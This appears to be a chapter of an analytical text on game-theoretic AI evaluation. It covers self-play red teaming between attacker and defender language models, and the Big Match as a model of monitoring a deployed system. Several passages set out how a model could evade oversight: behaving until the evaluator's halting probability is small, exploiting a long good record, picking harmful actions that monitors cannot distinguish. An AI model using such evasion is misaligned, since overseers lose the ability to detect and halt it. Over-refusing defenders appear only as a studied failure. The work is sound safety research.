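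Fortnow and colleagues estimate the value with a method that resembles repeated red teaming. The evaluator starts with equal weights on all its tests. In each round, an attacker finds the model strategy that best evades the current mixture, and the evaluator lowers the weights of the tests that did worst against that strategy. After T rounds, the average of the evaluator's mixtures is within 3√(ln(n)/T) of optimal, where n is now the number of tests. If the tests are 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ of them, and getting within 0.1 of optimal takes about a million rounds.

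The hard part is the attacker's search in each round, for which Fortnow and colleagues assume a device that can instantly answer any NP question. If the attacker's choice falls short of the best evasion by up to σ, the final mixture's error can grow by σ. In real red-teaming, whether by people or trained networks, the size of σ is usually unknown.

A fixed error is also too coarse when the value is close to zero. If the error is 0.01, an evaluator cannot distinguish a game in which it can catch the model one time in a thousand from one in which it can guarantee nothing. It would need an estimate accurate to within a percentage of the value itself. Fortnow and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such an estimate is strictly harder to compute than one with a fixed error, because it would reveal whether the value is exactly zero.

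These are worst-case results, and some enormous games are easy to solve. The capped delay game can have 2⁶⁴ starting steps, but its value depends only on which cap is larger. An evaluator can also get a uniform guarantee without computing the value, by fixing a list of tests and checking whether any model strategy evades more than a given share of them. This takes one search instead of a million, though the search may still be hard, and the evaluator needs a reason to believe it was complete.

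### What to report with a finite value

An evaluator that reports a finite value should state the caps on both sides, the tie rule, and how the value changes if the caps or the tie rule change. In the delay game, it might report that the value is 1 when test length and service life are both capped at 10,000 steps, and that it falls to 0 if the service life is one step longer. It should also say what ensures that the operator will retire the system on time. If the value is an estimate, the evaluator should give the error in the same units as the losses and describe how it searched for evasions.

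For the audit, the evaluator could report a value of 2/5 when both players use 100 equal steps, and a range from 1/3 to 1/2 with 101 steps, depending on the tie rule. It should add that its optimal strategy on the 100-step grid guarantees only 1/5 if the model can divide its concealment more finely. The simpler strategy of playing 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest guarantees at least 1/3 on all these grids and under all four tie rules, so the evaluator can use that figure in a safety case without settling which grid or tie rule applies.

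The delay game has no comparable fallback. Without caps, its lower value is 0, so any guarantee above 0 depends on the evidence that the model cannot wait longer than the evaluator can test.

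## Red teaming between trained models

Human red teams are slow, so developers also train language models to attack. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, a defender model answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. Training rewards the attacker when the answer is harmful and the defender when it is not. Researchers call this self-play when one model plays both roles. The attacker is the evaluator in this game, and the defender is the AI model being evaluated.

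Jaques (2025) argued in a talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, that such training points towards provably safe models. According to Jaques, the game has a Nash equilibrium, and at that equilibrium the defender responds safely to any prompt the attacker can pose. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Jaques co-wrote, contains the theorem and describes a working system, Self-RedTeam.

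### The equilibrium argument

The judge gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1, and the attacker gets the negative of that reward. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. In any equilibrium, no prompt gets an unsafe answer. If one did, the attacker could send that prompt every time and leave the defender with −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward must already be −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium.

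Red teaming between trained models can make a trained system safe only if an equilibrium exists among the strategies its networks can represent, training finds that equilibrium, and the judge's reward measures harm.

The defender sees the prompt before it answers. If it could choose its answer to each prompt separately, giving every prompt the answer with the highest payoff would be a dominant strategy. It would not need to randomise, and proving that an equilibrium exists would not require a minimax theorem. A real network cannot choose each answer separately, because the same weights produce all its answers, and a change that improves one can make another worse. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on what the networks can represent.

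An equilibrium may also be useless. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that always refusing can be an equilibrium strategy. Here, a prompt is malicious if no safe answer to it earns more than 0. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, the defender can do no better than refuse, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender's reward below 0. A defender that refuses malicious prompts and answers all others helpfully is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn 0, so the equilibrium reward does not distinguish them.

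The same slack affects safety when the defender samples its answers, as language models usually do, because the proof then bounds only the average reward on each prompt. Suppose that on some prompt a helpful answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1, and the defender answers helpfully with probability 2/3 and harmfully with probability 1/3. Its average reward on that prompt is 1/3. An attacker that already holds the defender's reward to 0 with malicious prompts gains nothing by sending this one, so the equilibrium is unaffected. But a user who sent the prompt ten times would have a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

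### What Self-RedTeam does

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles under different instructions. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it to make a harmful request look innocent or a benign one look harmful. Each role reasons privately before it writes. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender loses reward for harmful answers, for refusing benign prompts and for failing to refuse harmful ones. A defender that always refuses therefore loses reward whenever the prompt is benign, which removes much of the incentive to settle into the useless equilibrium.

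The system also rewards both roles for following the format, and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. These rewards are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximating limits on the allowed strategies, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of these limits is that the defender must not refuse benign requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on. The proof still works if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, but showing that such a defender exists is a large part of what a safety case would have to do.

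The proof also depends on how the rewards are weighted. If harm and refusal had equal weight, a harmful answer to a benign prompt would lose as much for the harm as it gained for not refusing. It would score 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof would no longer rule it out.

Liu and colleagues trained five models. The table gives results for the four that had already had ordinary safety training.

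| Model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | Benign requests answered that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 2.2% → 0.5% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 2.7% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 2.2% → 0.0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 98.4% → 93.6% |

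Jaques summarised the results as up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and 5% more refusals. Both figures appear to match the Llama model. The 95% is the fall in harmful outputs on plain requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%, and the model already handled these requests fairly well. The 5% is the fall in benign requests answered, from 98.4% to 93.6%, so refusals rose fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.4%.

The defenders improved greatly on disguised requests, but at an equilibrium with an accurate judge they would rarely or never give harmful answers. During training, the defender answered its own attacker harmlessly nearly 100% of the time. The trained defenders still failed on 21% to 54% of the disguised requests in the table, which come from the same collection as the training requests. An attacker free to choose any prompt could have gained by switching to them, so the trained pair was not at an equilibrium of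 the full game. Liu and colleagues write that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence".

Training against an attacker that was also learning did help. After self-play, a 14B model gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the disguised requests, compared with 50.5% for one trained on fixed attacks. Both had the same additional training on ordinary conversation. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. No tactic made up more than 30% of them, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks.

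In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the reward. If the classifier acting as judge misses some kind of harm, training neither rewards the attacker for eliciting it nor penalizes the defender for producing it. Liu and colleagues retrained the 7B model with a different classifier as judge, and it outperformed the version trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures. This is evidence that the gains do not come from exploiting one classifier's quirks, but the comparison would not reveal a harm that both classifiers miss.

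### Why one network may not be enough

A network with a fixed number of 16-bit weights has finitely many settings, so by von Neumann's theorem the game has a value if each player may draw a network at random from all of them. But training normally keeps one setting for each role, or one for both. An equilibrium between single networks is an equilibrium in pure strategies, and even a finite game may have none, as the two-area inspection showed. A language model randomises when it samples words, but only in ways that one setting of its weights allows.

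Averaging the weights of two networks does not mix their strategies. Suppose a defender has one parameter, a threshold, and refuses every prompt whose risk score is above it. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, it refuses prompts with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 half the time. With the average threshold, 0.5, it never refuses the first prompt and always refuses the second. No single threshold refuses any prompt half the time, so the set of threshold strategies is not convex, and a minimax theorem that requires convexity does not apply.

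Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are the best-studied case. A generator turns random numbers into fake data, such as images, and a discriminator scores data to tell real from fake. In one common version, the discriminator's payoff is the average score of the real data minus the average score of the fakes, and the generator is trained to minimise this payoff. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the game has an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives everything the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that an equilibrium may not exist when the generator cannot do this.

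In their one-dimensional case, the real data are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is a standard normal draw and w is between −1 and 1, so its fakes have a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator may use any scoring function whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

If the generator commits first, its best choice is w = 1 and u = 0. The discriminator's best reply is to score each point by its distance from 0, since real data lie farther out, which gives it a payoff of √(2/π), or about 0.80. But once the discriminator uses that score, the generator can lower the payoff without limit by raising u, which moves all its fakes far from 0, where they score higher than the real data. So no pair of single networks is an equilibrium.

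If the discriminator commits first, it can guarantee only 0, because the generator can set w to 0 and put all its output at a point whose score is arbitrarily close to the maximum, or arbitrarily high if there is no maximum. Between single networks, the lower value is therefore 0, and the upper value is 0.80.

Mixing closes this gap. Suppose the generator keeps w = 1 and draws u from a normal distribution with variance 3. Its output then has variance 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the real data, and every discriminator gets 0. The game has a value, but the generator needs a mixture of networks to achieve it.

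Some limited generators do not cause this problem. Farnia and Ozdaglar also show that an equilibrium exists in a similar game when the generator's output is always more spread out than the data. The discriminator then gives higher scores near 0, so the generator cannot improve its score by moving away.

They also trained three standard GAN designs on each of two image collections for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its payoff. In all six experiments it improved quickly, while its images got worse. A developer could test a red-teaming system the same way, by freezing the defender and training the attacker further. If the attacker improves, the pair was not at an equilibrium, but a failure to improve doesn't prove that it was, because the training method may have missed a better attack.

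### A limited minimax theorem for networks

These GANs had produced good images before the discriminator was frozen, so single networks can be useful without reaching an equilibrium. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. A payoff that is neither concave nor convex in the weights may still be linear in the functions or probability distributions that the networks represent. The red-teaming payoff is linear in this sense because it is an expected reward.

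If the players may use averages and mixtures of networks, and the sets of networks are compact, the game has a value by Sion's theorem. When the payoff is linear for both players and changes smoothly with the weights, a finite mixture nearly achieves that value, much as a short list of tests did in finite games. A single larger network can then replace the mixture. For example, a network ten times as wide can hold ten networks side by side and average their outputs by giving each a weight of 1/10. Gidel and colleagues give a similar construction for networks that produce random outputs.

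The guarantee holds only against smaller opponents. For any error ε, there is a pair of networks with p parameters such that neither loses more than about ε to any opponent with far fewer parameters. The opponent's maximum size grows as ε√p, up to a constant and a logarithm. If p is a billion and ε is 0.1, ε√p is about 3,200. A guarantee against attackers with a few thousand parameters is of little use to a developer whose users may attack with models as large as the defender. The theorem is also limited to simple fully connected networks whose random input is a single number, whereas language models produce text word by word.

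Gidel and colleagues trained one pair of small networks to play a Colonel Blotto game with three battlefields. The networks became steadily harder to exploit, even with a larger random input than the theorem allows. The experiment used a smoothed payoff, without the jumps that leave the Sion-Wolfe game without a value.

### Randomised classifiers

A similar game arises when an attacker makes a small change to each input of a classifier that sorts images or messages, to cause an error. The changed inputs are called adversarial examples. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the game with three points on a line. Half the data lie at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1.

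The classifier can choose between two rules. The left rule assigns class +1 to everything below −1/2, and the right rule assigns class +1 to everything above 1/2. Each rule is wrong a quarter of the time without an attacker and always wrong with one. Against the left rule, for example, the attacker swaps the points at −1 and 0 and leaves the points at 1, which the rule already misclassifies.

A classifier that chooses between the two rules by coin toss is wrong only 3/4 of the time. The attacker can still move every +1 point to 0, where both rules fail, but moving a point at 0 left or right fools only one rule. If the attacker also chooses left or right by coin toss, it can guarantee an error rate of 3/4. Randomising the classifier therefore closes the gap of 1/4 that deterministic classifiers leave in this example.

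Meunier and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, randomised classifiers close the gap between the minimax and maximin values. The attacker can move each input only a bounded distance, which makes its set of strategies compact. An input exactly on the boundary between classes counts as an error, which makes the payoff upper semicontinuous in the attacker's strategy. Fan's theorem requires these two properties for one player. The attacker has an optimal strategy, but the classifier may have only epsilon-optimal ones.

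The value again depends on which strategies are allowed. A rule that assigned every input to class −1 would ignore the input, as a defender that refuses everything does, so nothing the attacker did could affect it. It would be wrong exactly half the time, which is better than the coin toss.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker gets one try. If the classifier tosses a new coin for each attempt, an attacker that keeps moving a point from 0 to 1 has a 3/4 chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. A chatbot user can resend a prompt as often as the service permits, so a defender that relies on randomising needs a guarantee for the whole series of attempts.

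### One model in both roles

Self-play adds a difficulty when one set of weights plays both attacker and defender, because neither player can change alone. The two rewards sum to zero for every setting of the weights, so training cannot maximise their sum. Instead, it adjusts the probabilities of the words that each role wrote. Training makes the defender's answer more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely when the defender resists an attack, and does the reverse when the attack succeeds. All these changes affect the same weights, so improving one role can weaken the other.

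La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model playing both attacker and defender with shared weights settles into what they call self-consistency, in which its attacks no longer put real pressure on its defences. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a similar system but argues that opposed rewards stabilise training, because the two roles cannot both improve at once.

To separate the attacker and defender roles, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each role. They then had the attackers try 100 harmful requests on the original models. With 3B models, separate attackers succeeded 35% of the time, and attackers that shared weights with the defender succeeded 18% of the time. With 7B models, the figures were 24% and 9%. Separate attackers also did better against defenders trained by the other method, succeeding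 17% to 18% of the time, compared with 6% for shared-weight attackers.

These results support the claim that sharing weights produces weaker attackers, although the two methods also differ in how many weights they train. Whether separate adapters improved defence depended on the model's size. On disguised harmful requests, the 3B defender with separate adapters gave harmful answers 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Self-RedTeam. At 14B, separate adapters did worse, with 71% compared with 66% for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues reported 37% for a 14B model on the same kind of test, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the details of training and testing.

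*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures the conflict directly in a 35B model. It compares the directions in which the two roles would change the shared weights, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average over 500 episodes was −0.008, which is statistically distinguishable from 0 but so small that the two updates were almost unrelated in any one episode. A small conflict could still build up over a long training run. Separate adapters remove it because the two roles then change different weights.

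Separating the roles does not ensure that the attacker explores widely. Jaques expects that a defender that keeps patching its weaknesses will eventually force the attacker to cover the whole space of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that such a defender only delays the attacks' loss of variety. After twelve rounds of training, a measure of how much of the original variety remained was 0.891 with a defender that kept learning and 0.496 with a frozen one. Tava attributes the loss mainly to a reward that counts only success, which favours attacks similar to those that have already worked.

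*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger system that trains one attacker against many different defenders. This makes the attacks more varied because it encourages the attacker to target each defender's particular weaknesses instead of relying on one attack that works against all of them.

### Dropping the zero-sum form

Some newer systems also avoid zero-sum rewards. *MAGIC* uses an asymmetric game between an attacker and a defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which presents AdvGame, argues explicitly against zero-sum rewards. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, and such attacks teach the defender little about harm.

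AdvGame rewards the attacker if the defender complies when the original request is harmful, or avoids answering when it is benign. The attacker and defender are separate networks, and the judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

The equilibrium argument for AdvGame does not need a minimax theorem. Paulus and colleagues consider players that can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The defender then has a unique best policy whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has a unique best reply to it. As with the dominant strategy described earlier, a network may be unable to represent this policy. The penalty also stops the defender from ruling out any answer that the original model could give.

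The argument also lets the defender's policy depend on the original request, which a deployed defender cannot see. A question about picking locks might have started as a locksmith's request or a burglar's. If the attacker can turn both into the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often it does so, so the defender no longer has a policy that is best whatever the attacker does.

On a fixed set of disguised requests, AdvGame reduced a 7B Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The model kept its general abilities and still answered 94.4% of benign requests that looked harmful. The same method made a Llama model much more cautious, and the share of such benign requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

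The change in the game accounts for only part of this improvement. A version of AdvGame that kept the separate players and new rewards, but used a judge and training method closer to Self-RedTeam's, gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the disguised requests. The full system did so for 8.5%. That rate rose to 16.6% when the attacker stopped learning, to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when the training examples were generated with the latest weights instead of a running average. In these experiments, the judge and the stability of training mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. Defences that score well against fixed attacks still do worse when attackers adapt to them, as Paulus and colleagues found for both AdvGame and Self-RedTeam.

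## Imperfect monitoring of a long-running system

An evaluator monitoring a deployed AI system rarely sees everything the system does, but hidden information alone does not remove the value of a finite game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that von Neumann's theorem also covers games of imperfect information. A plan can depend only on what its player has seen, so hiding information reduces the number of plans, and a finite table stays finite. In the two-area inspection, neither player saw the other's choice, and the game still had the value −3/4.

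In such a table, each player randomly draws a complete plan at the start, whereas an evaluator would more naturally randomise each day. The two methods achieve the same results for players with perfect recall, who remember everything they have seen and done, but the results can differ for players who forget.

If play can go on forever, a system with a few states and two possible actions a day has infinitely many plans, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies.

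### The Big Match as oversight

The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957 and Blackwell and Ferguson solved in 1968. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a full proof of their result. When the game is applied to oversight, each day the model behaves or misbehaves, and at the same moment the evaluator leaves the system running or halts it for good.

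| Evaluator's payoff | Model misbehaves today | Model behaves today |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system running | 0 today, and play continues | 1 today, and play continues |
| Halts the system | 1 today and every later day | 0 today and every later day |

The evaluator wants a high average payoff per day. It catches the model misbehaving if it halts the system on a bad day, but loses a working system if it halts on a good one.

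The model can hold the evaluator to an average payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin each day, because running the system and halting it then each give 1/2 on average. What the evaluator can guarantee depends on whether it sees past days and whether it knows how long the system will run. If it doesn't know the length, it needs a single strategy that secures the guarantee in every sufficiently long run. Renault uses the term "uniform value" for a number that both players can secure in this sense, to within any small error.

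| Evaluator knows the number of days | Evaluator sees past days | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No | No | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### A halting rule that uses the record

An evaluator that sees past days can come close to 1/2 by keeping a score. The score starts at a whole number M, rises by 1 after each good day and falls by 1 after each bad one. On a day when the score is k, the evaluator halts with probability 1/(k + 1)², so it is certain to halt if the score reaches 0. If M is 9, it halts with probability 1% on the first day. Once there have been ten more good days than bad, the score is 19 and the probability is 0.25%.

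To see why this works, suppose first that a system still running at the end counts as 1/2. The rule then guarantees k/(2(k + 1)) at a score of k, which is 0.45 at a score of 9. If the model misbehaves that day, there is a 1% chance of a halt that counts as 1 and a 99% chance that the score falls to 8, where the guarantee is 0.444. If the model behaves, there is a 1% chance of a halt that counts as 0 and a 99% chance that the score rises to 10, where the guarantee is 0.4545. The average is 0.45 in both cases, so the model gains nothing from either choice.

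Counting a running system as 1/2 is almost fair, because the score cannot fall below 0 while the system runs. Bad days can therefore outnumber good ones by at most M. Over T days this costs at most M/(2T), so the evaluator's average payoff is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

With M at 9, the guarantee is 0.4455 over 1,000 days and about 0.450 over 10,000. With M at 99, it is also 0.4455 over 1,000 days but about 0.490 over 10,000. A larger M gives a better guarantee in the long run, but the evaluator has to tolerate more bad days first.

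The value exists here, but only an evaluator with a memory can secure it. A rule that uses only the date guarantees nothing, even if the evaluator sees every past day, because an evaluator that saw nothing could follow the same rule. Storing the score takes more and more memory, since the score can have about as many values as there have been days. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) reports a result by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Kouchy in which the number of memory states needed up to day n grows only as a power of log n.

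### Bad stretches after a good record

The guarantee covers the average since the first day, and a long record of good behaviour makes the evaluator less likely to halt the model when it starts misbehaving. Suppose M is 9 and the model has behaved for 1,000 days, so the score is 1,009. If the model then misbehaves for 100 days in a row, the evaluator has about a one in 9,200 chance of halting it during that time. The overall average remains high, but the evaluator earns almost nothing in those 100 days.

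A better rule cannot fix this. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows that in the Big Match the evaluator can guarantee only 0 if the guarantee must hold for the average over every sufficiently long stretch of days, wherever the stretch begins. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) explains why. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability 1% each day, independently of the past. Whenever the evaluator halts, the chance that the model misbehaves that day is only 1%. Over unlimited time, runs of 100 bad days, 1,000 bad days and longer will all occur by chance. During such a run, the evaluator earns something only if it has already halted on a bad day, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

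Neyman also considers ways of weighting the days in which moving any set of days one day later leaves its total weight unchanged. These weights are finitely additive, like the strategies in the proposed repairs of the larger number game. Some put all their weight on stretches of days that grow longer but are so rare that their share of all days shrinks to zero. Neyman constructs one weighting, fixed before play begins, for which the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1/2, even though the evaluator sees everything. With other weightings of this kind, the lower value can be any number from 0 to 1/2. A safety case that relies on a good long-run average therefore has to specify which average. The halting rule protects the average counted from the first day, but not the average over the worst month.

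### When the evaluator cannot see past days

Without any observation, the evaluator's strategy consists of a probability of halting on each day and a probability of never halting. As in the larger number game, for any ε > 0 there is a day N after which the evaluator halts with probability less than ε. The model can behave until day N and misbehave on every day after it. If the evaluator halts by day N, it halts on a good day and gets 0 from then on, and if it never halts, it gets 0 on every day after N. It can get a positive payoff after day N only by halting then, which happens with probability less than ε. Its average payoff over T days is therefore at most ε + N/T, which falls to ε as T grows. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the lower value is 0.

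The upper value is still 1/2, because the evaluator's reply in Neyman's proof depends only on the model's probability of misbehaving each day, not on observing what it does. If that probability never exceeds 1/2, the evaluator leaves the system running and expects at least 1/2 each day. Otherwise, the evaluator halts the system on the first day the probability exceeds 1/2, expecting at least 1/2 each day before then and more than 1/2 from then on. The gap between the upper and lower values is therefore 1/2. *Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002) gives this game as an easy example of one without a value.

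The same tail argument works in other games with finitely many states. *On values of repeated games with signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2014) describes an example by Eran Shmaya with eight states and two actions per player. In effect, each player has a button and sees nothing of the other's play. If both press, the one who presses later gains 1/2 on average and the other loses 1/2. A player who never presses loses 1/2 to one who does. If neither presses, or both press on the same day, the payoff is 0. The lower value is −1/2 and the upper value is 1/2. In a second example, one player sees every state and action while the other sees nothing. The lower value is −1/2 and the upper value is −1/6, so that game has no value either.

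The gap in the Big Match depends on how bad it is to halt a system that is behaving. An evaluator that believes the model is dangerous might regard a halt on a good day as a partial success. If such a halt yields h every day instead of 0, the evaluator can guarantee h without observation by halting at once and, by the tail argument, can guarantee no more. With observation, the value is 1/(2 − h). Observation therefore adds little when h is 0.8, since the value is then 0.833, but it provides the evaluator's entire guarantee when h is 0.

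The gap also depends on the model changing its behaviour over time. If the model misbehaves with the same probability q every day, the evaluator can toss a single coin to decide whether to halt on the first day or never halt. Its average payoff is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that if the model has one additional action, the evaluator can still secure 1/2 against fixed odds with a device that has two internal states, but no rule based only on the date can secure close to 1/2. A model with frozen weights can still vary its odds, since its inputs may reveal the date or how long the system has been running.

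### A known end date

If the evaluator knows when the system will stop, it can guarantee an average payoff of 1/2 per day without seeing anything. On a day with m days left, including that day, the evaluator halts with probability 1/(m + 1). The expected total payoff from the remaining days is exactly m/2, whatever the model does.

This is easiest to check backwards from the end. Suppose the rule earns (m − 1)/2 from the last m − 1 days. If the model misbehaves with m days left, a halt earns m, and continuing earns 0 today and (m − 1)/2 later. The expected total is

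(1/(m + 1)) × m + (m/(m + 1)) × (m − 1)/2 = m/2.

If the model behaves, a halt earns 0, and continuing earns 1 today and (m − 1)/2 later, so the expected total is

(m/(m + 1)) × (1 + (m − 1)/2) = m/2.

Over N days, the rule is equivalent to drawing one of N + 1 equally likely outcomes at the start: a halt on day 1, on day 2, and so on through day N, or no halt.

The value is therefore 1/2 at every fixed length N, but when the length is unknown, no strategy guarantees the evaluator any positive amount at every sufficiently long length. As N grows, the daily halting probability in the strategy that earns 1/2 shrinks towards 0, and the limiting strategy never halts, which guarantees only 0.

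The evaluator can do badly by planning for an end date that is too early or too late. If it plans for 1,000 days and then leaves the system running for 100,000, a model that behaves for the first 1,000 days and misbehaves afterwards holds the average payoff to 0.005. If it plans for a million days and the system stops after 1,000, a model that misbehaves every day holds the average to about 0.0005. The strategy that secures the value depends on the cap, but the value is 1/2 under any cap, unlike in the capped delay game, where it changed with the caps.

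Knowing the chance of retirement is as good for the evaluator as knowing the date. If the operator retires the system with probability 1% after each day, the system lasts 100 days on average when the evaluator never halts it. By halting it with probability 1/101 each day, the evaluator guarantees an expected total payoff of 50, half of the 100 days. But if the true chance of retirement is 0.01%, the system would last 10,000 days on average without halting, and this rule usually halts it within a few hundred. If the model always behaves, the evaluator then gets about 1% of the possible payoff.

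### What the evaluator needs to see

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum game of this kind has a uniform value if it has finitely many states and actions and both players see the current state and all past moves. Their proof also shows how an evaluator can use the record of past play. Each day the evaluator plays as if it discounted future payoffs at some rate, which it lowers after high payoffs and raises after low ones. A higher rate gives more weight to the near future. In the Big Match, the evaluator is therefore less likely to halt after good days and more likely to halt after bad ones.

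The strategy requires the evaluator to see its own daily payoffs, which it may be unable to do. Coulomb (2003), in *Stochastic games without perfect monitoring*, and Rosenberg and colleagues studied games in which each player instead receives a random signal that depends on the state and both players' moves. They proved that these games have a long-run lower value and a long-run upper value, which may differ. The evaluator has a single strategy that secures almost the lower value in every sufficiently long game. For each evaluator strategy, the model has a single reply that holds the average payoff to about the lower value in all such games.

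The lower value depends on the evaluator's signals but not on the model's. *On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2001) computes it by replacing each day's payoff with the worst payoff consistent with the evaluator's signals. In the unobserved Big Match, running the system produces the same signal whether or not the model behaves, so the worst consistent payoff is 0. Better monitoring would raise the lower value of this game, but hiding the evaluator's records from the model would not.

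Even a poor monitor can give the evaluator the same lower value as perfect observation. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 2% of bad days and 1% of good ones. The evaluator can then work out the share of bad days from the long-run frequency of alarms, so the worst payoff consistent with the signals is the true payoff. The formula of Rosenberg and colleagues therefore gives a lower value of 1/2. The lower value is also 1/2 for an evaluator that reads the full logs for 1% of days, chosen at random after each day ends.

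This guarantee takes a long time to achieve with a weak monitor. With alarm rates of 1% and 2%, the evaluator needs about 15,000 days (40 years) to estimate the share of bad days with a standard error of ten percentage points. If each round is a single task instead of a day, a busy system might supply as much evidence in an hour. The monitor must also cover every kind of misbehaviour. If one harmful action raises alarms exactly as often as good behaviour does, the model can always choose that action, and the lower value returns to 0.

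Coulomb proved in 1992 that in games with a single state that play can leave, such as the Big Match, an evaluator that sees only whether the system is still running can guarantee the lower value by using the same odds every day. The evaluator in the unobserved Big Match therefore lacks a stronger guarantee because it lacks observations, and more memory would not help.

### Private information on both sides

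A game can lack a value even when players see every move, if each has private information. The theory began in the 1960s with reports by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). They studied players who repeat the same game while one or both know a fixed fact that the other does not. According to *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), they proved that the infinitely repeated game has a value if only one player has private information, but may have none if both do.

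In one example, the evaluator and the model each receive a private bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. Each day the evaluator says "same" or "different". Simultaneously, the model submits two guesses of the evaluator's bit, one that counts if the evaluator says "same" and one that counts if it says "different". If the evaluator's word does not correctly describe the two bits, the payoff is 0. If it does, the evaluator loses 1 when the guess for that word is right and gains 1 when it is wrong. Both players see all the moves but not the payoffs.

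The model could always guess right, because if the evaluator's word is true, the model can work out the evaluator's bit from its own. But its guesses would then reveal its bit, and an evaluator that knew both bits could choose the false word every day and lose nothing. Each player would like the other to reveal its bit first.

The upper value is 0. The model can hold the evaluator to 0 by guessing at random. An evaluator that knows the model's strategy can also get 0 by waiting until the model's guesses reveal nothing more about its bit. Suppose the evaluator then thinks the model's bit is 1 with probability 3/4. It can use a few moves to reveal just enough about its own bit that the model thinks that bit is 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. If the probability is 3/4, the evaluator says "different" from then on. The two ways for the bits to differ are equally likely, and the model's guesses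 no longer depend on its own bit, so the guesses are right as often as they are wrong. If the probability is 1/4, the evaluator gets the same result by saying "same" from then on.

If the evaluator commits first, the model can wait until the evaluator has revealed everything it will reveal. If the evaluator has revealed nothing, the model reveals its own bit. The evaluator's word is then true half the time, the model guesses right whenever the word is true, and the evaluator loses 1/2 a day on average. If the evaluator has revealed its bit completely, the model keeps its own bit secret, and the average loss is again 1/2. The evaluator does best by revealing its bit partly, so that the model puts the probability of a 1 at 1/4 or 3/4. The evaluator then loses 1/4 a day on average whether or not the model reveals its own bit, so the lower value is −1/4. The evaluator cannot avoid this loss by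 waiting for the model to reveal its bit, because the model can pretend to reveal it to draw out the evaluator's information.

If the number of days is fixed and known, this game has a value. *The value of Markov Chain Games* shows that the values of such games approach a limit as the games get longer. When the length is unknown, the players cannot both guarantee that limit.

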